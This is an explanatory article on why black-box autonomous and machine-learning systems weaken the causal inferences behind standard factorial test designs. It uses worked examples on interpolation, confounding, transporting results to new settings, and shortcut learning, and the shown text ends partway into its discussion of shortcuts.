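# Why black-box systems undermine the causal inferences that standard test designs depend on

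## How does a standard test support claims about conditions nobody tested?

A black-box system is one whose way of turning inputs into outputs the tester does not know, either because the system learned it from data or because the developer keeps it secret. The usual example is a neural network that recognises objects in camera images. Engineers test such systems much as they test other machines. They run the system under a few chosen conditions, measure its performance, and use the results to predict how it will perform under conditions they never tried. That prediction depends on knowing what causes the system's behaviour, which testers of a black-box system do not know. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, lists this problem first among six core challenges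 in testing autonomous military systems.

Testers have to predict how a system will behave in some conditions because they cannot test it in all of them. Suppose ten conditions matter, including range, lighting and weather, and each can take five values. That makes 9,765,625 combinations. At ten minutes a trial, running continuously, testing each combination once would take about 186 years, and five values is a simplification for range, which varies continuously. Porter and colleagues see only two ways to provide assurance across an operational space, the full set of conditions in which people expect the system to work. Testers can try every scenario in it, or they can try some and generalise to the rest.

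Testers want to know where the system does well and where it does badly, and an average over the tested conditions can mislead them. DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013), training material from the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests, gives an example. A submarine's mine-detecting sonar seemed to do worse in a follow-on test than in the initial one because the second minefield held a different mix of mines. When analysts broke the results down by type of mine, they found no significant change in the performance of the sonar array they were comparing.

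### Four steps

Test designers identify the system's use cases, the outcomes that matter, the conditions that might affect those outcomes, and a set of test points from which they can infer performance across the conditions. Porter and colleagues keep these steps for autonomous systems, but they think autonomy changes how well the standard techniques for each step work.

A use case is a job the system has to do. For a system that makes decisions, one recommendation is to break each job into tasks and mark which decisions the system makes by itself. A mine-clearing robot might choose its own path and decide which objects are mines, while a human decides whether to disarm them. The robot's own decisions are then the main thing to test.

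The outcome, which statisticians call the response, should give as much information per trial as possible. DOT&E advises testers to record a missile's miss distance instead of a hit or miss, and the time a chemical detector takes to raise the alarm instead of whether it raised one. A continuous measurement lets testers reach the same confidence with fewer trials.

A factor is a condition that a tester varies or records because it may affect the outcome, and a level is a value of that factor in the test. Testers can vary a candidate factor deliberately, hold it constant, or let it vary and record its value. In a test of the Apache helicopter that DOT&E uses as an illustration, the planners varied four factors: the aircraft version, support from an unmanned aircraft, day or night, and attack or reconnaissance. They held the opposing force's type and skill constant and treated weather and crew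 fatigue as noise. Testers can do none of this for a factor nobody has thought of, and DOT&E tells its staff to brainstorm every potential factor before deciding which to control.

A test point is one combination of levels that the testers try. The simplest plan, a full factorial design, includes every combination of the chosen levels. Four factors at two levels each, as in the Apache test, give 16 combinations. Testers should then run the trials in random order. DOT&E gives the example of a crew that fires all its short-range shots first and all its long-range shots last. The crew improves with practice, so the system looks poor at short range and excellent at long range. A random order breaks the link between range and practice, though it cannot separate a factor from something that always accompanies it.

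### From four test points to a fifth

Suppose a camera system has to detect vehicles. The testers choose two factors, range (near is 1 km, far is 3 km) and light (day or night), and run 400 trials at each of the four combinations. They code the lower level of each factor as −1 and the upper level as +1.

| Test point | Range, x₁ | Light, x₂ | Detections in 400 trials | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
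| Near, day | −1 | −1 | 384 | 0.96 |
| Far, day | +1 | −1 | 344 | 0.86 |
| Near, night | −1 | +1 | 360 | 0.90 |
| Far, night | +1 | +1 | 320 | 0.80 |

A main effect is the average change in the response when one factor goes from its lower level to its upper one. Going from near to far lowers the response by 0.10 both by day (0.96 to 0.86) and by night (0.90 to 0.80), so the range effect is −0.10. Going from day to night lowers it by 0.06 at either range, so the light effect is −0.06. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Here range has the same effect by day and by night, so the interaction is 0.

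Analysts put these numbers into a fitted response model:

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂ + error

The constant b₀ is the average of the four rates, 0.88. Each of the other coefficients is half the matching effect, because a move from −1 to +1 covers two units. NIST's *Process Improvement*, the experimental-design chapter of a handbook from the US standards institute, works through a two-factor case with the same structure, also with an interaction of zero. For the camera system the fitted model is

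predicted detection rate = 0.88 − 0.05x₁ − 0.03x₂

The test didn't include dusk or a distance of 2 km, but the model can still predict the detection rate for a vehicle 2 km away at dusk. Both factors are halfway between their tested levels, so x₁ and x₂ are both 0, and the predicted rate is 0.88. Interpolation, which means predicting at untested conditions between the test points, makes a four-point test useful to someone who will work in conditions it didn't include.

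With 1,600 trials, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the prediction runs from about 0.86 to 0.90. It is this narrow because every trial contributes to every coefficient. In an illustration from DOT&E, fitting one model to all the data shrank the confidence intervals by 25 to 50 percent, compared with analysing each condition separately. But the interval for the prediction accounts only for chance variation in the 1,600 trials, and its calculation assumes that the model has the right factors and the right shape.

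The model's good fit is not evidence that it holds between the tested conditions. The full model has four coefficients and the test produced four rates, so it would have fitted any four rates exactly. NIST points out that this is a mathematical property of such models, and recommends running a few extra trials at the centre of the design as a check. If the camera system detects 87 percent of vehicles at 2 km and dusk, the analysts have some reason to trust the model within the tested range, but if it detects 60 percent, they should not trust the model even for interpolation.

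NIST restricts interpolation to factors with a continuous scale, such as temperature or time, because nothing lies "between" two suppliers or two operators. Testers can therefore interpolate between day and night to make a prediction for dusk only if they measure light as a quantity. They also have to choose a scale, and the trials don't show which one to use. Dusk falls near the middle of a logarithmic brightness scale but almost at the night end of a linear one, which lowers the prediction from 0.88 to about 0.85.

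NIST considers extrapolation generally riskier than interpolation and wants additional real data to confirm both. Extrapolation covers conditions outside the tested range, such as a vehicle 5 km away at night, for which the model predicts a detection rate of 0.70. It also covers new values of any factor the testers never varied. If every trial took place in clear weather, a claim about fog is an extrapolation even at 2 km. The same equation gives an impossible detection rate of 1.01 for a vehicle at zero range in daylight, and the arithmetic doesn't show where the predictions stop making sense.

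### When factors act together

Unlike the invented example, a 16-run test of an air-to-ground missile, which DOT&E uses in the same course, has an interaction that isn't zero. The testers varied range, altitude, airspeed and missile variant, each at two levels, and measured how far the missile landed from its target. Averaging the runs by range and airspeed gives the following miss distances.

| | Lower airspeed | Higher airspeed |
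|---|---|---|
| Short range | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| Long range | 9.9 | 40.8 |

Three of the averages are close together, and the last, for long-range, high-airspeed shots, is about four times as large. From the first three alone, an analyst who assumed that range and airspeed act independently would have predicted a miss of about 8 for those shots. The test revealed the error because its factorial design included that combination of conditions.

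The test provides much less evidence about the airspeeds in between. At long range, the fitted model's prediction rises in a straight line from 9.9 to 40.8, passing roughly 25 halfway. The real missile's performance might instead hold steady over most of that interval and then worsen sharply. None of the 16 runs can distinguish these two possibilities.

Interactions can involve more than two factors. A model with three factors can include a three-way interaction term, but NIST notes that analysts often leave it out for simplicity. Such a simplified model could not have represented some failures of automated vehicles. Slides from NIST (2024) include one failure involving pedestrians that arose from the combination of the car's angle, rain and the direction of the sun. In another, a car did not brake for a trailer with a white side against a bright sky; the trailer's high ride height and position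 across the road also contributed. A test that varied these conditions one at a time could have missed both failures.

Testers also have to vary factors independently. Suppose the camera testers had run only two of their four test points, near by day and far by night. They would have seen the detection rate fall from 0.96 to 0.80, but could not have said how much of the 0.16 drop came from range and how much from light. This is called confounding, which occurs when two factors change together and their effects can't be separated. Specialists in designed experiments also call it aliasing.

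Test designers sometimes deliberately accept confounded effects to save test points. Each added two-level factor doubles the size of a full factorial design, and 20 factors would need more than a million test points, so designers often run a fraction of the combinations. Say the camera testers want to add a third factor, camouflage, without adding any test points. They can camouflage the vehicle at near-day and far-night and leave it bare at the other two points. The camouflage column then equals x₁x₂, the product of the range and light columns. The analysts' estimate of the camouflage effect is therefore that effect plus the interaction between range and light.

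NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* describes this trade-off and the assumption behind it, "sparsity of effects", which is that the interaction is small compared with the main effect. That is often reasonable, but it would have been wrong for the missile, where the interaction between range and airspeed (16.6) was larger than the effect of range (15.2) or of airspeed (14.3). The designer of a fractional test can work out from the design which effects it mixes up, but can't do this for a factor that nobody wrote down.

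### Why the method works for aircraft

The camera trials supplied four numbers, and the analysts assumed the straight lines between them. NIST's *Is there a simple model?* says that this kind of model requires the response to vary smoothly over the experimental range, because polynomial models are likely to miss a sharp falloff. Adding squared terms lets the analyst fit a curve, but the curve is still smooth. Similarly, Miller (2023) writes in *Statistical Methods Development Work for M&S Validation* that plans for live military tests usually suit a linear model, which can miss ridges and multiple peaks. This is one reason he recommends designs that spread points through the whole space when testers use simulations.

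The tester needs some reason, from outside the trials, to expect a smooth response to the right factors. For aircraft, that reason comes from physics. The flight envelope is the set of conditions, such as speed and altitude, within which an aircraft can fly safely, and engineers can predict its edges from aerodynamics. As Porter and colleagues describe it, engineers test near those edges, infer that the aircraft is safe between them and fails beyond them, and skip most of the points inside.

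US law relies on this kind of inference. *Proof of compliance* (2014), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a manufacturer to show, by tests or equally accurate calculations, that a large aeroplane meets the flight requirements at each appropriate combination of weight and centre of gravity. The manufacturer must systematically investigate every probable combination only if compliance "cannot be reasonably inferred from combinations investigated". The physics is settled, so regulators could list parameters that may be critical in a flight test. The rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, gives weight, loading, airspeed, power and wind as examples.

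Aircraft do have abrupt changes in behaviour. Past a certain angle to the airflow, a wing stalls and loses much of its lift, and a smooth curve fitted to data from a few gentle manoeuvres would not predict this. But engineers know roughly where to look for stalls, and the same regulation requires the manufacturer to show the aeroplane's stalling characteristics at each altitude up to the maximum expected in operation. Theory justifies smooth interpolation over most of the envelope and identifies where it would be dangerous.

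Designed experiments have never needed a full theory of the thing under test. NIST starts from what it calls a "black box" process model, in which the experimenter controls some inputs, measures some outputs and fits an equation that links them. The equation contains no chemistry or physics. However, the people who run a factory process can generally list what goes into it, such as the temperature, the pressure and the ingredients, and experience gives them grounds to expect that a slightly hotter oven will produce a slightly different product. Their ignorance is mostly about the size of the effects, which factorial designs are good at measuring.

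Someone testing a system that makes decisions may not know which inputs affect those decisions. According to Porter and colleagues, traditional test designs handle uncertainty about measurement, which more or better data will reduce, but not uncertainty about whether the factors in the test are the ones that drive the system. Aerospace engineers have little of this second kind of uncertainty because the same aerodynamics governs different aircraft, whereas two decision-making systems can do the same job using entirely different information.

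### Kinds of system

The tester needs a decision model in place of aerodynamics, meaning an account of which information drives the system's decisions and how. This is easy for some systems. Porter and colleagues count even a landmine as autonomous, since it "decides" whether to explode, but a pressure mine doesn't worry testers because everyone understands that weight sets it off and that it cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. A sentinel robot that shoots approaching enemies has a similar task, but its tester has to ask how it recognises an enemy and how it judges distance. Without those answers, the tester can infer little from results in one field about how the robot will behave in another.

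How hard it is to find the answer depends partly on the system's design. In a symbolic system, the processing steps have meanings that people can read. For example, the rule "if the object is closer than 50 metres, stop" shows that distance matters. A sub-symbolic system, such as a neural network, works through quantities that have no such meaning individually, such as the activations of thousands of units, so reading them usually doesn't show which factors matter.

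Systems also differ in how their parts connect. A modular system passes information through a series of components. A monolithic system takes in all the inputs together and produces the outputs with no intermediate result for the tester to inspect. Porter and colleagues sketch a modular vision system in which one small neural network turns pixels into edges and later modules build corners, shapes and finally a whole object. Each network is sub-symbolic inside, but the tester knows what goes into it and what should come out. Both distinctions are matters of degree, and the types tend to go together. Deep neural networks are mostly sub-symbolic and monolithic, while systems of explicit rules tend to be modular. Developers often prefer deep neural networks because they are easier to optimise for high performance.

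Even when a symbolic system's rules are readable, there can be so many that nobody can foresee how they will combine. But testers can inspect the code and, for instance, measure how much of it their trials have exercised. NIST notes that such measures do not apply to many machine-learning components, so testers may only be able to count how many combinations of input conditions they have covered.

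Secrecy can make any of these systems opaque. Porter and colleagues report that the development programmes they had dealt with refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions and, to protect their algorithms, refused to let testers fit recording instruments. A system that its developer fully understands can therefore be a black box to the people who have to certify it. Porter and colleagues want the Defense Department to address this by obtaining contractual rights to the decision software and its data. Those rights would help less with a neural network whose own developers do not understand how it decides.

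Whatever the source of the opacity, a claim about an untested condition rests on two assumptions. First, to accept the figure of 0.88 for dusk, a tester has to assume that range and light are causal factors, meaning that changing either one alone changes the camera system's behaviour, and that no unrecorded condition caused the differences in the results. Second, the tester has to assume that the response has a known form between the test points, and beyond them for any claim about 5 km or fog.

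## What does a designed experiment show about causes, and what does it leave open?

Porter and colleagues question both assumptions in their Challenge 1. With a black-box system, testers cannot be sure that the tested factors are causal or that the response has a known form, so they have weaker grounds for interpolating or extrapolating. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) still lists this problem among current challenges, and warns that black-box components "lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios".

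In a traditional test, Porter and colleagues write, risk comes from "uncertainty in measurement, not uncertainty in the causality of test factors". More trials reduce measurement uncertainty. If the camera testers ran 6,400 trials instead of 1,600, their confidence interval for dusk would be half as wide. But if the camera system responded to something that merely accompanied the light level in the trials, the interval would be just as narrow and the prediction would fail wherever that other factor was missing. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on experimentation in organisations that use AI, makes a similar point about observational studies, where even an estimate from millions of data points is credible only under assumptions that connect the data to the causal question.

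### What a randomised factor shows

Challenge 1 doesn't prevent testers from learning about causes by experiment, because randomisation works even on a system they don't understand. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* (Msaouel, Lee and Thall, 2023) explains the logic for medicine. When a coin flip decides which patients receive a drug, neither the doctor's preferences nor the patient's condition can influence the choice. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes is then an unbiased estimate of the drug's average effect on patients like those in the trial.

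Similarly, if the camera testers randomly choose which trials to run by day and which by night, they can conclude that running a trial at night lowers the detection rate by about 0.06. This is a real causal effect regardless of how the system works, and it is an average over the vehicles, backgrounds and weather in the trials.

Running a trial at night, however, changes several things at once, since there is less light and drivers turn their headlights on. Randomisation assigns these changes together, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. Perhaps darkness lowers the detection rate by 0.06 and the headlights do nothing. Or perhaps darkness lowers it by 0.30 and the headlights, which are easy to spot, raise it by 0.24. Either way, the testers observe a fall of 0.06. An enemy driver will leave the headlights off, and the system would then detect the vehicle at 1 km 90 percent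 of the time in the first case but only 66 percent in the second. The testers can't tell which case is true by running more trials with the headlights on.

Medical statisticians know this as the problem of multiple versions of treatment. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use the example of surgery, where the result depends partly on who operates. They write a patient's outcome as Y(a, k), where a is the treatment (1 for surgery, 0 for none) and k is the version, such as the surgeon. A trial that randomises patients between surgery and no surgery identifies

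E[Y(1, K(1))] − E[Y(0, K(0))]

where E means the average over patients and K(a) is the version a patient would receive under treatment a. This is the effect of surgery averaged over the surgeons who happened to operate. It is the right number for a patient who can't choose a surgeon, or for a health service that will go on employing the same ones. A hospital with different surgeons may get different results. Analysts can ignore versions only if they make no difference to the outcome, so that Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for any two versions k and k′.

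If the surgeons differ and the trial's records show who operated on whom, analysts can sometimes estimate a separate effect for each surgeon. The camera testers can't estimate separate effects for night with and without headlights, because all their night trials had headlights.

Testers also can't solve the problem by splitting every bundle, because almost every manipulation is a bundle. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* points out that a treatment typically comes in many variations at some level of detail. Its example is breastfeeding, which can be exclusive or supplemented and can stop early or continue for months. Even darkness alone reduces contrast and adds noise to the image. Testers therefore need to know which parts of a bundle the system responds to, so they can separate those and leave the rest together.

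### Sixty successes at the edge of the road

Porter and colleagues illustrate the problem with an autonomous car. In many parts of the world, the edge of a road coincides with a rise in the ground, such as a kerb or a bank of earth. A car trained and tested only in such places may learn to detect the rise instead of the edge, and learned systems do make this kind of substitution. The car would appear to detect road edges perfectly well, but it would drive off a cliff because the ground there falls instead of rising.

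In *Briefing to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board*, Porter and Wojton (2020) divide the car's decision into a goal, a perception and a procedure. The goal is to stay on the road. The car perceives no sharp rise, so it drives straight ahead. The goal is sound, and driving straight ahead would be correct if the road continued. The fault is in the perception, and tests on roads with kerbs don't reveal it.

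An example with invented numbers shows how little those tests reveal. Suppose the testers point the car at 60 road edges, all of which have a rise, and count a success each time it turns back before crossing the edge. They consider two models of how the car decides to turn back. In model A it detects edges, and in model B it detects rises. The models predict the following success rates.

| | Edge with a rise | Edge without a rise | Mix: 70% with, 30% without |
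|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: the car detects edges | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Model B: the car detects rises | 98% | 2% | 69% |

The car succeeds in all 60 trials. To find a lower bound on its true success rate, the testers calculate the rate p at which 60 successes in a row would have a 5 percent chance. Solving p⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.95. Under either model, they can correctly claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the car succeeds at least 95 percent of the time at edges like the ones they tested.

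To compare the models, the testers need the likelihood of the result under each, which is the probability of what they observed if that model is true. The likelihood is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 0.30, under both model A and model B, so the ratio of the two is 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds on A after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A tester who thought A four times as probable as B before the test should still think so after 60 straight successes.

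More trials of the same kind don't help distinguish the two models. With 588 successes in 600 trials, the lower bound increases to about 97 percent, but the likelihood ratio is still exactly 1 because both models make the same predictions for every edge that has a rise. Only a trial at an edge without a rise could distinguish them.

Randomisation would not separate the effect of the edge from the effect of the rise either. Suppose the testers flipped a coin at each site to decide whether to point the car at the edge or along the lane. The results would show, correctly, that pointing the car at an edge causes it to turn. But at each of these sites, pointing the car at the edge also means pointing it at a rise, so the results would not show whether the car was responding to the edge or the rise.

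Suppose the car goes into service where 30 percent of edges have no rise. If model B is right, its success rate is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.692, or about 69 percent. Much smaller differences between the test roads and the new ones would also matter, because under model B the success rate falls below 95 percent once slightly more than 3 percent of edges lack a rise.

Porter and colleagues treat the failure at the cliff as evidence that the tester had the wrong decision model. Some testers would call it a discontinuity, a large change in behaviour following a small change in conditions, but the car has turned at rises all along and continues to do so. Its behaviour seems to change only to someone who assumed model A.

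The same gap exists in safety tests of language models. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for inferring behaviour in use from a test: enough trials to detect a difference, test inputs that represent the inputs in use, and robustness that extends beyond the particular test items. The 60 road trials meet the first requirement reasonably well, but they do not represent roads without kerbs, and under model B the car's success does not extend to those roads.

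### Carrying a result to other roads

The 69 percent figure is a weighted average, and it is an instance of a general formula. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask when researchers can carry a causal effect from the population they experimented on to one where they have run no experiment. They call this transportability. In one of their examples, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and estimate the effect of a treatment in each age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the answer is

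P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

The asterisk marks the new setting, New York, and do(x) means that someone sets the treatment to x, as in an experiment, rather than just observing it. The researchers take the result for each age group z from the Los Angeles trial, multiply it by that group's share of New York's population, and add up the products. For the car, x is pointing it at an edge, y is turning back in time, and z is whether the edge has a rise. Model B then gives 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.3, as before.

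The formula holds only under certain conditions. Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting*, a tutorial for epidemiologists, set out the current version. The original experiment must be sound, and the treatment must be the same thing in both settings. The variables in z must also account for every relevant difference between the settings. Pearl and Bareinboim express this by letting s stand for whatever differs between the two places and requiring that

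P(y | do(x), z, s) = P(y | do(x), z)

The formula requires that, once the researchers know x and z, knowing which city a person lives in doesn't improve their prediction of the outcome. It also requires positivity, which means that every value of z in the new setting occurred in the study. For this version of the formula, z must be something the treatment doesn't change. The researchers also have to know how common each value of z is in the new setting.

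The road test breaks the positivity condition because the testers never tried an edge without a rise, so they can't estimate P(y | do(x), no rise). If they know that 30 percent of the new edges lack a rise, they can still bound the overall success rate. The success rate on those edges could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, which puts the overall rate between 69 and 99 percent. Testers who never thought about rises would predict 98 percent for the new roads, without noticing that they had assumed anything about kerbs.

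Testers can also go wrong by recording a proxy instead of the variable that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the Los Angeles researchers recorded language proficiency, which varies with age, instead of age itself. People with the same proficiency may differ in age between the two cities, so the results for each proficiency level may not hold in the other city.

Something similar could happen to the car's testers. Suppose model B is correct, every urban edge in the test region has a rise, and a tenth of the rural edges have none. The testers record only whether a road is urban or rural. The car succeeds at 98 percent of urban edges and about 88 percent of rural ones, so they conclude that rural roads are harder. In the new region, half the edges are rural, so the formula predicts a success rate of about 93 percent. But 60 percent of the rural edges there have no rise, so the car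 succeeds at only 40 percent of rural edges and 69 percent of edges overall. The prediction is 24 percentage points too high, even though the testers varied a factor, found that it made a difference and reweighted their results correctly.

Comparing data from the two settings may not reveal such a mistake. Pearl and Bareinboim show that two different causal processes can fit the same data but require different transport formulas. They conclude that choosing between the formulas requires knowing the mechanisms that make the settings differ.

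A tester can't avoid the choice by putting everything into z. A car whose software never changes responds only to current and past sensor readings, so a complete record of them would account for every relevant difference between the settings, and the tester wouldn't need to know which readings matter. But two drives almost never produce identical readings, so almost no value of z in the new setting will have occurred in the test. The tester has to group the readings into broader categories, such as "rural" or "edge with a rise". Grouping is safe if the system responds in the same way to everything in a category, and the tester needs a decision model to know whether it does.

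Even the assumption of unchanging software is often false. The Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), on testing AI-enabled systems, warns that developers normally reconfigure these systems rapidly, which makes it harder to generalise from any particular test. For chatbots, the mix of future inputs is also uncertain. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that what users type depends partly on their own choices and on the system's replies. An evaluator can write down a probability distribution for future conversations, but that is no reason to expect conversations to follow it.

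### Do all experiments have this problem?

The argument so far doesn't depend on the system being a machine, and some researchers say much the same about trials on people. According to *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials*, a trial's estimates apply to its own sample, and researchers need a justification to extend them to anyone else, including the population they drew the sample from. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials of how AI affects the people who use it, advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration.

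This objection is correct about the logic. No finite test can rule out every unrecorded difference between the trials and the world, so testers who insisted on a guarantee could not approve aircraft or drugs either. Challenge 1 is more convincing as a claim about how much testers know before the first trial, because they use that knowledge to decide which differences to worry about.

For example, Msaouel and colleagues discuss trials that compare drugs targeting HER2, a protein that drives the growth of some breast cancers. A doctor can apply the results to a new patient whose cancer HER2 drives, even if she has no connection in time or place with the trial's participants, because her cancer grows by the same mechanism. So the doctor knows from biology what to put in z in the transport formula.

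Doctors also tend to need a weaker assumption than testers do. Msaouel and colleagues explain that survival under each of two treatments may differ between the trial and the clinic, as long as the difference between the treatments stays the same. That is enough for choosing a treatment, but someone certifying a car has to know how often it will leave the road, so the success rate itself must be the same in testing and in use.

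Medical knowledge doesn't always make transport easy. Webster-Clark and colleagues illustrate the method by trying to apply the results of a chemotherapy trial, which enrolled 3,871 women between 2002 and 2010, to 46,739 women diagnosed between 2018 and 2022. HER2 status was unknown for 53 percent of the women in the trial, because testing was less common then, compared with 10 percent of the later group. The researchers had to combine "negative" and "unknown" into one category, which made their estimate less reliable. But they knew which missing variable to worry about, unlike the testers who never thought about kerbs. Such analyses are now established enough in medicine that the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology has endorsed a set of principles for them, which *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents.

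Engineers can use aerodynamics to support causal claims about aircraft. Conventional software has no physics behind it, but engineers can read the code. In the NIST slides *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshop*, Kuhn notes that life-critical aviation software has to pass a check called modified condition/decision coverage (MCDC). For each decision in the code, engineers must show that every condition can change the outcome by itself. If a program brakes when an object is close and the car is moving, they have to show that changing either condition alone can change whether the program brakes. This is a direct search for causal factors, and it works because the conditions are written in the code. Kuhn points out that engineers can't apply the check to neural networks, where no line of code refers to an object such as a kerb.

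The testers of a learned system therefore start with less knowledge than doctors, aircraft engineers or conventional programmers do. They do know what sensors the system has, what task its developers trained it for and perhaps what data the developers used. A car with no means of measuring height, for example, can't be detecting rises directly. But models like A and B are often both consistent with this knowledge.

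### Why common sense is a poor substitute

People are black boxes too, yet a driving examiner may watch a learner for less than an hour, on streets with kerbs, and then let her drive on any road in the country. The examiner doesn't consider that the learner might mistake a cliff for open road. Porter and colleagues describe common sense as the mental models we assume other people use to deal with the world. In effect, common sense is a decision model that works for nearly everyone. They warn against assuming that it works for machines.

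In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each possible example as valid or invalid, and write f\* for the correct one. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables holds an incorrect interpretation and will repeatedly get haiku wrong in the same way. Let F_h be the set of all interpretations that people actually hold. An exam works if its questions form a "keystone set", meaning that anyone whose interpretation is in F_h and who answers every question correctly must hold f\*. Because people misunderstand things in only a few ways, a short exam can be enough.

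For a human driver, F_h contains model A and not model B, so a few successes at the kerb settle the matter. For a machine, the examiner must also consider interpretations that no person would hold. Mancoridis and colleagues state that a human exam is valid for language models if the models' set of possible interpretations is the same as the human set. (It is enough for the models' set to lie inside the human one.)

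They then looked for mismatches by asking seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, however, the models failed 40 percent of the time when asked to produce an example of it and 40 percent of the time when asked to edit one. They also misclassified about 27 percent of examples, while random guessing would misclassify 50 percent. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so the rates are weak evidence of what current models can do. People, too, sometimes recite definitions they can't apply, so some of these failures may not be unique to machines. But one of the paper's examples is hard to imagine in a person. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

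People apply their expectations about other people to machines. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers used the results to predict which questions people would trust each model to answer. When mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models did worse than smaller ones, because a short interaction left people overconfident about what those models could do. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who saw it solve the harder problems would naturally trust it with the easier ones.

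Employers make a similar assumption when they hire. They test for specialist skills because they can rely on adult candidates being able to see, reason and hold a conversation. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) write in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* that there is "no safe common foundation" of this kind for AI systems, because they share neither our evolutionary history nor our development. A system can contain more factual knowledge than any person and still be unreliable at perceiving a cluttered room.

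Common sense can also make testers too pessimistic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against dismissing an ability because a system doesn't show it in a recognisably human way. A language model may fail a question because of the prompt's format, much as a child may fail a psychologist's test because she misunderstood the wording.

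## Why do learned systems respond to things the tester did not vary?

A learned system can learn to rely on any feature that predicts the right answer in its training data, including features that no person would count as part of the task. In an example from the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems, a vehicle that has to recognise stop signs might stop whenever its vision component detects a certain shade of red, whatever the object's shape or orientation.

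A tester could easily miss this. Suppose she varies distance, lighting and angle of approach, and runs half her trials at a stop sign and half at a junction without one. The vehicle stops at every sign and drives through every other junction. But the signs are the only red objects on her test range, so she has never tested how the vehicle responds to red without a sign. As with the car that detected kerbs, more trials of the same kind would not help.

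The guidebook attributes the problem to how developers build these components. Engineers choose a type of model and a set of training data, but nobody writes the rule the system follows. The exact patterns the system uses depend on the training data as well as the code and design goals, so evaluating the rule directly can be impossible. Training data are also finite, and data that represent combat against a foreign adversary are hard to get. The guidebook warns that testers may therefore struggle to generate suitable test cases and may be overconfident in good results.

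### What training rewards

A network learns to recognise stop signs from labelled images. For each image, it outputs a probability that a sign is present. A formula called the loss function turns this into a penalty, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights to make the penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this over many images. The penalty depends only on the labels and the outputs, so two networks with the same outputs on the training images get the same penalty, even if one responds to shape and the other to colour.

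Training can even favour the wrong feature. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 images, half of which contain a stop sign. Every sign is the same red. Branches or snow hide the outline of 100 signs, and 50 of the images without a sign contain something else in that red. In a new town, 20 percent of the scenes without a sign contain that same red, on awnings and parked cars.

| Rule | Training images | Held-out images | New town |
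|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for the shade of red | 99.5% | about 99.5% | 90% |
| Stop for the octagon | 99.0% | about 99.0% | 99% |

The red rule makes half as many errors in training. A network that combined colour and shape might do better, but it could classify at most 50 more images out of 10,000 correctly, so once a network has learned colour, training does little to make it learn shape.

The middle column shows why the developer doesn't notice. Developers usually hold back a random part of their data and measure accuracy on it after training. This reveals whether a network has merely memorised its training images. But the held-out images come from the same cameras and roads, so red objects are as rare in them as in the training images, and the red rule does just as well.

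Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, can often get by on the question alone. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work out how weakly ordinary training discourages this. Call the question Q, the image V and the answer A. The lowest average loss for a model that uses both inputs is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the question and seeing the image. For a model that ignores the image, it is H(A | Q). The difference is the information that the image adds:

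H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Suppose that yes and no are equally common answers, that the image always determines the answer, and that the wording alone makes the right answer 90 percent certain. A model that guesses blindly has an average loss of 1 bit. Reading the question reduces this to 0.47 bits, and using the image as well reduces it to 0. If the wording makes the answer 99 percent certain, reading the question alone reduces the loss to 0.08 bits, so the image can provide only the last 8 percent of the possible improvement.

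In principle, training still favours the model that uses the image whenever this difference is above zero. In practice it may not, and Ahmed and colleagues suggest this is because the language part of the model has had so much training before it receives any images that it makes most of the available improvement first, leaving little to drive learning in the visual part.

The loss does not constrain how the network responds to inputs that never occur in training. Ahmed and colleagues make this point about blank images and images unrelated to the question, and it applies equally to a red awning at a junction. The network's response to such inputs depends on which of the solutions that fit the training data equally well training happened to reach.

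### Shortcuts and underspecification

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those in the real world. One of its examples is a network that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach. Here the shortcut is to rely on the grass, which predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

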